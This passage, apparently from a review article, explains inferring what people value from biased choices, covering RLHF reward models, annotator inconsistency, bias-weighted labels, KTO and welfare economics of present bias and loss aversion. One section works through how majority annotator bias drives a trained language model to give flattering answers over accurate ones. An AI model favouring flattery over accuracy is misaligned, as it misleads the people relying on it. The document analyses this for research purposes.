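The optimistic results are least reliable for behaviour that pays off only much later, even without bizarre rewards. In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An analyst who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 percent of their actions correctly. An analyst who understands the goal could in principle predict all of them, but a few mistakes about details, such as when the person takes a break, would bring their accuracy below 99 percent.

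Scoring the predictions by their probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the first analyst gives the boring task a probability of 99 percent every day, the second must give the person's actual actions an average probability of about 94.6 percent to score as well. At an average of 94 percent, the wrong explanation scores higher. In Hong and colleagues' terms, the fit hardly changes when the inferred reward changes completely, so m is close to zero and their bound allows a very large error.

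The two explanations lead to different predictions when the person's circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first analyst will predict that the person carries on with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the few predictions that depend most on the reward and focusing on those instead of on average accuracy.

The kind of data also matters. Internet companies often have short snapshots of many people, in which someone on day 40 of a plan looks the same as someone who enjoys the task. Longer records of one person can be systematically incomplete. A website may log every evening a student spends reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed, so the data include the effort but not the reason for it.

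Steinhardt and Evans also give an example in which a bias delays the one informative action. Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, and the analyst wants to infer how much she values having it done. Using a model that allows only for random noise, the analyst is very confident after six days that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. When she does finish, the analyst concludes that her whole record is noisy, and the estimate returns to roughly where it began. With a second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it, the analyst never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

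To use the second model, an analyst doesn't need to know how strongly Alice discounts, or even whether she does. Including discounting as a possibility is enough to prevent the false confidence, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a rough model of the right bias is much better than none. An analyst who used the first model and stopped watching on day six would have cancelled Alice's deadline reminders.

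## Biased comparisons in language model training

Developers of AI language models use the noisy-rational formula to learn from people's comparisons of two answers. They fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and use the scores as the values in the formula, usually with α = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

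A bias that most annotators share ends up in the reward model's scores. Suppose three people in four choose a flattering answer over an accurate one, although all of them would prefer the accurate one on reflection. The model then scores the flattering answer higher by ln(3) ≈ 1.10, and hiring more annotators only makes that estimate more precise.

The second stage magnifies the error. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(score gap / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of ln(3) multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The trained model will hardly ever give the accurate answer, even though a quarter of the annotators chose it.

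### Answers without a preference behind them

Some annotators may have no preference that a bias could distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. They place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, to genuine preferences. Preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind fall in between. A fourth category, measurement artefacts, covers failures of the task, such as an annotator misreading the instructions.

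Their diagnostics check whether someone answers consistently when the answer shouldn't change. A researcher can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or ask about related cases. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of conversations with language models, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale:

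| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a standard greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

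The researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, so the cases don't show that genuine preferences are rare. The researchers also categorized each case based on their own interpretation.

To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests they judged equivalent, and 17 percent of the ratings within those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

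Only some of this inconsistency would harm a reward model. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24 percent did, and the averages were 80 and 65. A larger panel would remove the first kind of error but not the second, because the wording of the reactor requests pushed people in the same direction.

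Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how inconsistency affects majority judgments. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within one type of harm, such as threats to privacy, and divided this by how much the ratings varied across random sets of requests. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio, then repeatedly sampled five people per request and counted ratings above 50 as "harmful". They report that dropping the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment for 18.6 percent of requests.

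Their detailed counts suggest a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the majority on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. It takes both counts together to reach about 18.7 percent. They also write that filtering shifts the average rating by 13 points, but 13 points is the gap between the two halves' averages. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Li and colleagues also aimed for 64 percent of the requests to be moderately harmful, the range where majorities flip most easily.

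It is also unclear whether the more consistent half of the annotators judged better. By this measure, someone who rates every request about drugs at 90 is more consistent than someone who distinguishes a question about preventing overdoses from a request for a recipe. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which could mean that they were more careful or that they reacted to the topic and ignored the details. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

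They recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's questions, which costs little and would expose people who answer at random. But someone who always chooses the more flattering answer would pass that test. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give perfectly stable ratings.

### Trusting suspect labels less

Horter and colleagues look for bias in each choice instead of in each annotator. Their method has four steps:

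1. A language model acts as a detector. It reads the question and both answers and estimates how likely each answer is to be the more biased one, with the answers in both orders.
2. A formula turns the bias score of the answer that the annotator chose into a choice precision for that label.
3. The reward model learns from all the labels, each with its own precision.
4. The developers train the language model on the reward model's scores as usual.

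In the larger of their two experiments, the formula was

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − bias score)))

A label with a bias score of 0.2 gets a precision of nearly 1, a score of 0.4 gives 0.5, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.002. Labels that look biased therefore have almost no effect on the reward model.

The score must depend on the chosen answer as well as the question. Most people who read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, commit the conjunction fallacy by judging her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A label from someone who avoids this error is particularly useful, but a method that distrusted every answer to the question would discard it.

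Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases on 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to one sound answer and one biased answer. They generated the labels themselves, without human annotators, normally with three choices of the biased answer for every choice of the sound one.

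CogBias trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on various mixtures of labels and counted how often it then gave the sound answer to new questions. Before this training, the model did so 42.4 percent of the time.

| Biased labels per sound label | Precision fixed at 1 | Precision adjusted by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, fixed precisions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as a precision of 1, and so did randomly chosen precisions. The adjusted method did not significantly lower performance on a separate test of truthfulness. On BRU, it raised the share of sound answers from about 10 percent with ordinary training to 49.2 percent, which is no better than choosing at random between the two answers. BRU had only 21 questions.

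### How large the difference in precision must be

A short derivation explains most of these results. Take one question with three biased labels of precision α_b and one sound label of precision α_s, and let g be the score of the sound answer minus the score of the biased one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the labels' probability, which is

3 × ln(1 + exp(α_b × g)) + ln(1 + exp(−α_s × g))

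At g = 0, the slope of this curve is (3α_b − α_s) / 2. The curve has a single lowest point, so the fitted g is positive only if the slope at zero is negative, which means

α_s > 3 × α_b

The reward model therefore favours the sound answer only if the sound label has more than three times the precision of each biased one. With five biased labels, it needs more than five times the precision. If α_s = 1, the fitted advantages are:

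| Precision of each biased label | Fitted advantage of the sound answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 |

A fixed precision fails because the ratio is always 1. Lowering every label's precision to 0.5 doubles the false advantage from 1.10 to 2.20, just as a lower α doubled the temptation's apparent advantage in the first section. Random precisions fail because they are no higher for sound labels on average. The derivation also implies that a method that uses only the question will fail, since it gives all four labels the same precision. When Horter and colleagues tried this on BRU, 9.4 percent of the answers were sound.

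Lowering the precision of a biased label weakens its effect but does not make it evidence for the sound answer. If all four annotators had chosen the biased answer, the reward model would score it higher at any positive precision, unless the model had learned otherwise from similar questions. By contrast, an analyst who knows that β = 0.7 can infer that someone who chose the temptation prefers the later option, because a model of present bias specifies how far the bias shifts each value. Horter and colleagues' method needs no such model, but it needs some people to have chosen well and a detector that can identify them.

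The results for individual biases show this dependence. Sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points, compared with ordinary training, on the 21 biases where the detector picked out the biased answer more than 85 percent of the time. They rose by at most 1 point on the four where it was right less than 55 percent of the time. Horter and colleagues note that poor detection didn't reduce the share of sound answers further, but it could hardly have done so, because ordinary training had already reduced that share to 1.8 percent. With equal numbers of sound and biased labels, a detector that consistently picked the wrong answer could create a bias that the labels didn't contain.

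Even a small difference in the detector's scores can change which answer wins. If the detector gives the biased answer a score of 0.52 and the sound one 0.48, the formula assigns them precisions of 0.027 and 0.083. The sound answer's precision is 3.1 times as high, which is just enough to overrule three annotators out of four. If the scores were swapped, a three-to-one majority for the biased answer would count as about nine to one.

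For some biases in CogBias, the detector's scores initially ran in the wrong direction. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the scores where necessary. The examples show which direction counts as a mistake, which Mindermann and Armstrong proved cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Probability theory determines the correct answer to the question about Linda, but it is less clear what a detector should do when three in four people prefer cautious advice about their savings. If the detector treats caution as loss aversion, the reward model will learn to favour bolder advice, whether or not those people care more about losses. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

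### Building prospect theory into the training objective

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that trains a language model to maximise a value function modelled on the one in prospect theory. The method uses loss aversion rather than trying to remove it from people's feedback.

KTO doesn't need comparisons. Each example is one answer with a label that says whether it is desirable. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began, and let z be the average of r over the answers the model now gives. Then

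value of a desirable answer = λ_D × 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (r − z)))

value of an undesirable answer = λ_U × 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (z − r)))

Here z is the reference point, and b controls how quickly the curve flattens. Making a good answer more likely than the reference point counts as a gain, but each further increase adds less. The S-shaped logistic curve replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function because the power function made training unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full range of answers a model could give.

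As people normally use it, KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and diminishing sensitivity but not its loss aversion, which would mean setting the weight on bad examples (λ_U) above the weight on good ones (λ_D). Both weights are 1 by default, and with equal numbers of good and bad examples, the recommended settings weight the good ones 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as the bad ones. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made bad examples count twice as much as good ones, close to the 1992 loss aversion estimate of 2.25, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest that extra weight on bad examples might still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

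The remaining features seem to help. Removing the reference point lowered scores by 3.6 points on the reasoning tasks and 4.0 on school mathematics problems. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that flattens only for gains lowered them by 9.4 and 11.0 points.

Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though it used only good-or-bad labels. On the mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. In another test, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the desirable examples.

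These results show that the objective works well for training models, but they don't show that it describes how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

KTO also does not correct a bias that most annotators share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers and λ_D = λ_U, each KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. They present this as protection against noisy labels, since DPO can leave the minority's choice more likely than the majority's if it was much more likely to begin with. But if three in four labels are biased, the majority's choice is the biased one. KTO also gives little weight to examples that conflict sharply with what the model has already learned. That helps if those examples are mislabelled,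 but not if they come from the few annotators who avoided the bias.

KTO has since become a standard option, largely because good-or-bad labels are easy to collect. *ToolRec* (2026) applies it to suggested queries in on-device assistants, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts its objective to learn from labels of safe and unsafe behaviour in control tasks. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code. Its labels depend on whether a program works, so there are no human judgments for prospect theory to describe.

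Newer comparisons do not show that KTO is the best method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested five such methods on tasks that differed from the training data, and found that the choice of data often mattered more than the choice of method. When they trained a model with KTO on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 51 percent of the time. Training on artificial preferences about news articles raised this to 83 percent. With the same data, DPO reached 78.5 percent, and training the model to imitate the preferred summaries reached 83.4 percent.

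KTO normally learns from a fixed collection of answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found that training on fresh answers from the model itself gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high, for KTO and two other methods. Fixed answers worked as well once they updated the reference model during training and limited how much any single word could affect the result. Most of the improvement came from the updates. They derive the limit from prospect theory's probability weights. This assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of text as they misjudge those of gambles, which Liu and colleagues concede may not be true. The same changes made training on mathematics problems more efficient. Answers to those problems are right or wrong however people perceive them, so the benefit may have little to do with human biases.

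## Deciding which departures from rationality are mistakes

Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to specify which answers their detector should treat as mistakes. Every method that separates biases from preferences needs a similar assumption about what counts as a mistake. An analyst who estimates someone's β and then plans as if it were 1 has assumed that the pull of immediate rewards is an error, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that such an assumption cannot be derived from behaviour. Economists and philosophers have defended several ways of choosing one, which can lead to different advice for the same person.

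### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without any theory of what people really want. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person's choice between x and y changes with a condition such as the date of the decision, the order of a list or which option is the default, the two stay unranked.

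People who disagree about psychology can all accept this criterion. Bernheim and Rangel prove that its rankings never run in a circle, and that no other criterion that avoids overruling people's choices can rank more options. But it often gives no answer. In the running example, the person takes the temptation, worth 8, on the spot, but in advance picks the later option, worth 10:

| Choices that count | Better option |
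|---|---|
| All of them | Neither |
| Only those made in advance | The later option |
| Only those made on the spot | The temptation |

If the later option were worth v instead of 10, the person would choose it in advance whenever v was above 8. On the spot, they would choose it only if 0.7 × v was above 8, which means v above 11.4. If v is between 8 and 11.4, the criterion cannot rank the two options.

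Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves a very wide range of distant rewards unranked. They work out what it implies for sophisticated people with present bias, counting every sequence of choices that someone could offer them. With β = 0.7 and δ close to 1, a reward ten periods away ranks above a reward of 8 next period only if it is worth more than 8 / 0.7⁹, or about 198. The threshold is this high because someone could tempt the person with a smaller immediate reward at every step. At the last step, the person would accept anything above 0.7 of the final reward. Foreseeing that, they would accept anything above 0.7 × 0.7 of it one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about retirement.

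To rank more options, the analyst has to exclude some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those where evidence shows that the person misread the options, perhaps because they overlooked or forgot something or wrongly forecast the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to. By this standard, a choice is a mistake if the person misread the options and chooses differently when better informed.

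The definition has an odd consequence for present bias. The person who takes the 8 knows that the alternative is 10 next period, so they have not misread the choice, and the definition gives no reason to exclude it. A naive gym member, however, signs the contract with a wrong idea of how often they will go. The evidence therefore supports excluding the purchase as a mistake, but not the later decisions to stay at home.

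### Looking for signs of a mistake

Misunderstandings are also easy to miss. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that included tasks with objectively right answers. Comprehension checks missed a substantial share of the wrong choices on these tasks.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) suggests a broader set of warning signs. People are more likely to choose against their own interests when they choose passively, the decision is complex, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing a product to them, or the costs and benefits come at different times. Monthly gym contracts have several of these features, since they renew automatically, sales staff promote them and the effort comes before the benefit.

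Such features justify suspicion but don't show what the person would have preferred. Beshears and colleagues discuss six approaches to finding that out, including making people decide actively, looking at what they choose once they have experience, and asking them what they want. These approaches can give conflicting results, as when a lifelong smoker still smokes after years of experience but says they want to quit.

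Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) propose modeling people's mistakes explicitly. They argue that, with some additional assumptions, an analyst can use choices to infer both what people want and how they fail to get it. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences.

A bet could distinguish a false belief from present bias. In an earlier example, a person with no present bias believed that three in ten delayed offers fall through, and so behaved as if β were 0.7. An analyst could offer this person a choice between two bets that settle on the same day. One pays 5 if a stranger's delayed offer comes through, and the other gives an 80 percent chance of 5. The person takes the 80 percent chance because they think the stranger's offer has only a 70 percent chance of coming through. If such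 offers always come through, a present-biased person with accurate beliefs bets on the stranger's offer instead, so the analyst can tell that the first person is mistaken and which belief to correct.

The inference assumes that people bet to win, which few would dispute. But the method works better for false beliefs than for tastes, because the analyst can check how many delayed offers are honored but has no similar record of how much someone ought to care about next week.

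### Whether the present self should count

Many economists who study present bias judge a person's welfare by their long-run preferences, which means keeping δ and setting β to 1. One argument for this is that the person holds those preferences at every earlier date and abandons them only when the temptation is immediate.

Bernheim and Rangel offer a more formal argument. Suppose we count only decisions in which someone commits to a whole plan at once, and exclude those made in stages because they don't reflect a single point of view. When someone divides a budget over time, the only plan that cannot be improved on under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is the one that looks best at the start. From that point of view, present bias favours only the first period. If that period is short, the result is almost the same as setting β to 1.

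The objection to judging people's choices by what they prefer in advance is that their preferences in the moment are also their own. Perhaps people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking people which of their choices should count cannot settle this, because they would have to answer before the moment of temptation, and anyone who raises the objection already rejects choices made from a distance as the standard.

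A possible compromise is to call a change an improvement only if none of the person's selves, past or future, would object. In the running example, the earlier self would object to the temptation and the self at the moment of choice would object to waiting, so switching from either option to the other is not an improvement. Absurd plans can also pass this test. Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. If someone plans to save everything for the last day of their life, then no change to that plan counts as an improvement, even if they have no present bias, because spending anything earlier would make the last self worse off.

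Sometimes the analyst can give advice without resolving the disagreement. Someone who thinks that half of the present bias is a legitimate taste might give the later reward a weight of 0.85. Waiting would then be worth 8.5, which is still more than 8. Any weight above 0.8 makes waiting the better choice, so only people who regard more than two thirds of the bias as legitimate would disagree.

### Whether losses hurt as much as people expect

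Whether loss aversion is a mistake depends partly on whether people correctly predict how losses will make them feel. Deborah Kermer and colleagues argued in 2006 that loss aversion is a forecasting error. People in their gambling studies expected losses to affect them more than gains of the same size, but the losses had less emotional impact than they had predicted. If this is true in general, loss-averse people are wrong about a consequence of their choices, which is one of Bernheim and Rangel's grounds for excluding a choice.

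Losses may really hurt more than equal gains please. Someone who would lie awake after losing 100 has a good reason to refuse an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. Advice should therefore depend on the λ that describes how the person experiences losses and gains, which may differ from the λ that describes their decisions. A person who decides as if λ = 2 values this bet at ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25 and refuses it. If losses turn out to feel only 1.2 times as bad as gains feel good, the bet is worth 15 and they should have taken it, as they should whenever the experienced λ is below 1.5.

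How people gamble for small sums in a laboratory is weak evidence of how larger losses would affect them, because someone who is barely bothered by losing a few dollars might never get over losing a house.

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, analyse what this disagreement means for policy. The concert ticket from an earlier section shows how much can depend on it. Its owner has λ = 2 and won't sell for less than 100. Without loss aversion, the ticket would be worth 50 to them. Somebody else values it at 80, and the government pays sellers a subsidy of 25, so the owner sells for a total of 105:

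| Effect on | If loss aversion is a bias | If the loss really hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 105 − 50 = 55 | 105 − 100 = 5 |
| Buyer, who pays 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | −25 | −25 |
| Everyone together | 30 | −20 |

The seller behaves identically in both columns, but the subsidy does good in one and harm in the other.

Policies can also change the reference point. Warning an employee to expect a bonus of 300 instead of 500 spares them a painful disappointment if losses really hurt. If the pain doesn't count, the warning matters only if it changes what the employee does. In an earlier version of their paper, Reck and Seibold conclude that lowering reference points generally makes people better off, unless other biases or effects on other people outweigh the benefit. But whether price changes make people better off depends strongly on whether reference dependence is a bias. When they applied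 their analysis to German workers, they found that small increases in the normal retirement age were beneficial, but that the effect of financial incentives to retire later was ambiguous.

### Biases that may come from difficult calculations

Both sides of these arguments assume that λ and β describe how people respond to losses and delays. Recent experiments suggest that these parameters may partly describe how people cope with options that are hard to value.

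In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes containing money. A lottery paid the participant the contents of one box, which the computer picked at random. Each lottery also had a riskless version, called a deterministic mirror, which paid the average of all 100 boxes. For example, if 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the lottery gives a 90 percent chance of $25 and the mirror pays exactly $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

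To measure loss aversion, Oprea asked people to choose between nothing and a set of boxes, half containing a loss of $10 or $15 and half containing a prize. The prize rose in steps of $2. Anyone who turned down a mirror with a loss of $10 and a prize of $16 gave up a certain $3, the average of its boxes.

The main experiment had 184 participants, each of whom valued both lotteries and mirrors. Their lottery valuations implied a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2. Loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and the usual misweighting of probabilities was 97 percent as strong. People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also departed further from expected value with lotteries (correlation 0.62). In a separate group of 113 students, who had five times as much money at stake, loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries.

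Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, and that economists should not treat them as preferences when judging welfare. He allows that people may dislike losses, but denies that their valuations of lotteries reliably show it. As a rough illustration, suppose someone has a λ of 1.8 and the same errors affect lotteries and mirrors equally. Removing the mirrors' share would leave a λ of 1.16 using the main result, or 1.37 using the students' result. Oprea warns that the two kinds of error need not be equal, so these figures mainly show how uncertain the remaining loss aversion is.

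The most serious criticism is that the mirrors confused people. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that 75 percent of participants answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median valuation of a mirror was correct, while median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

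Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more than a 90 percent chance of $25. About 3 percent did so in earlier studies. He also points out that careless answers can look like the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who always picks a value near the middle of the scale will overvalue a 10 percent chance and undervalue a 90 percent chance, for both lotteries and mirrors.

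Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, responds that his critics made two changes at once, dropping most of the participants and switching from means to medians. With means, even the participants who answered every question correctly made errors with mirrors in the direction that prospect theory predicts. These errors still predicted their choices with lotteries.

The two descriptions are compatible. Most participants who made no comprehension errors valued mirrors correctly, and most of the others in that group erred in the same direction. But the means don't show whether those who erred were using a systematic shortcut or being careless, because carelessness also pushes the means in that direction.

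Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues tested Oprea's comparison of lotteries with riskless tasks in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They made it clearer that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and separately analyzed only the tasks that people had understood. Either way, aversion to small risks remained strong in the lotteries but was much weaker in the riskless tasks. These results weaken Oprea's case, but they don't show how much of loss aversion is error, because the researchers did not measure λ itself.

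Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea studied choices between payments at different dates in a similar way. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, summarise four kinds of evidence that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake. People discounted more hyperbolically if they were less certain of having made their best choice, and if they answered repeated questions inconsistently. Their discounting was also strongly correlated with how they handled similar calculations that involved no delay. More complex problems also made their discounting more hyperbolic.

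A numerical example shows how difficulty could produce this pattern. Suppose a person really discounts at a steady 3 percent a month, but finds delays hard to judge and treats them all as closer to six months than they are. A delay of d months counts as 3 + d/2 months, while an immediate payment keeps its full value. The weight on a delayed payment is then

0.97^(3 + d/2) = 0.913 × 0.985^d

This is exactly the formula for present bias, with β = 0.913 and δ = 0.985, although the person has no special taste for immediate rewards. The usual correction, setting β to 1, would make the estimate less accurate. The person's choices imply a weight of 0.76 for a payment a year away, and the correction raises it to 0.83, but the true weight is 0.69.

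Bernheim and colleagues doubt that low confidence is a sign of error. They found that people often report it because they don't know how a choice will turn out, rather than because they think they chose badly. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey on lotteries with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they meant by it. In 74 percent of the cases where not knowing the outcome was the main reason, people said it made it hard to tell which option was best. Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence alone doesn't prove a mistake, and they base their conclusion about discounting on all four kinds of evidence.

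That conclusion is about money. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment, people were clearly present-biased about tedious work but only slightly so about money. If present bias came only from difficulty judging delays, it should have affected both.

These results are a problem for any method that treats λ or k as a stable trait. When Oprea asked people to name a price instead of choosing from a list, their valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. An estimate of λ therefore depends on the form of the question as well as on the choice of gambles. A better method might let the size of the correction depend on how hard each choice is, perhaps judged by how often people contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. It might then correct someone's choice of a complicated insurance policy but not their choice of lunch.

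### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to correcting preferences at all. An analyst who does so tries to work out what someone would have chosen if they had reasoned properly. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. The objection applies equally to Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction, which assumes that expected utility describes the decisions people would want to make.

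Suppose someone would sell a concert ticket for no less than 100 but would pay only 25 to get one. An analyst who assumes λ = 2 can explain both prices by saying that the ticket is worth 50 to them. With better reasoning, the person might see that their two prices conflict, but not which single price to adopt. A single price of 30 or 90 would be just as consistent as 50. The 50 comes from the analyst's model, and there may be no fact about the person that makes it right.

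The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether corrected preferences lack a basis in psychology, and the three economists answered him in *'On the Econ within'*. The economists would prefer policies that help people make their own choices. A recommender system can only partly follow that advice, because it still has to put something at the top of the page.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion avoids the objection because they respect choices for their own sake, not as evidence of an underlying preference. But this means they could say only that any price between 25 and 100 for the ticket is defensible.

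Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that one can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An analyst who relies on structural rationality looks for a coherent version of someone's existing preferences, without having to claim that a hidden part of the person holds it. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't single out one price for the ticket, because many prices would be coherent.

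People can sometimes correct their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those principles. Many revised their choices to fit the principles. Such a revision is better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion, because the person who made the choice agrees that it was a mistake.

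The same procedure would help less with present bias. The person in the running example could become consistent by always waiting for the 10 or by always taking the 8, and which they preferred might depend on whether the 8 was available immediately when the researcher asked.
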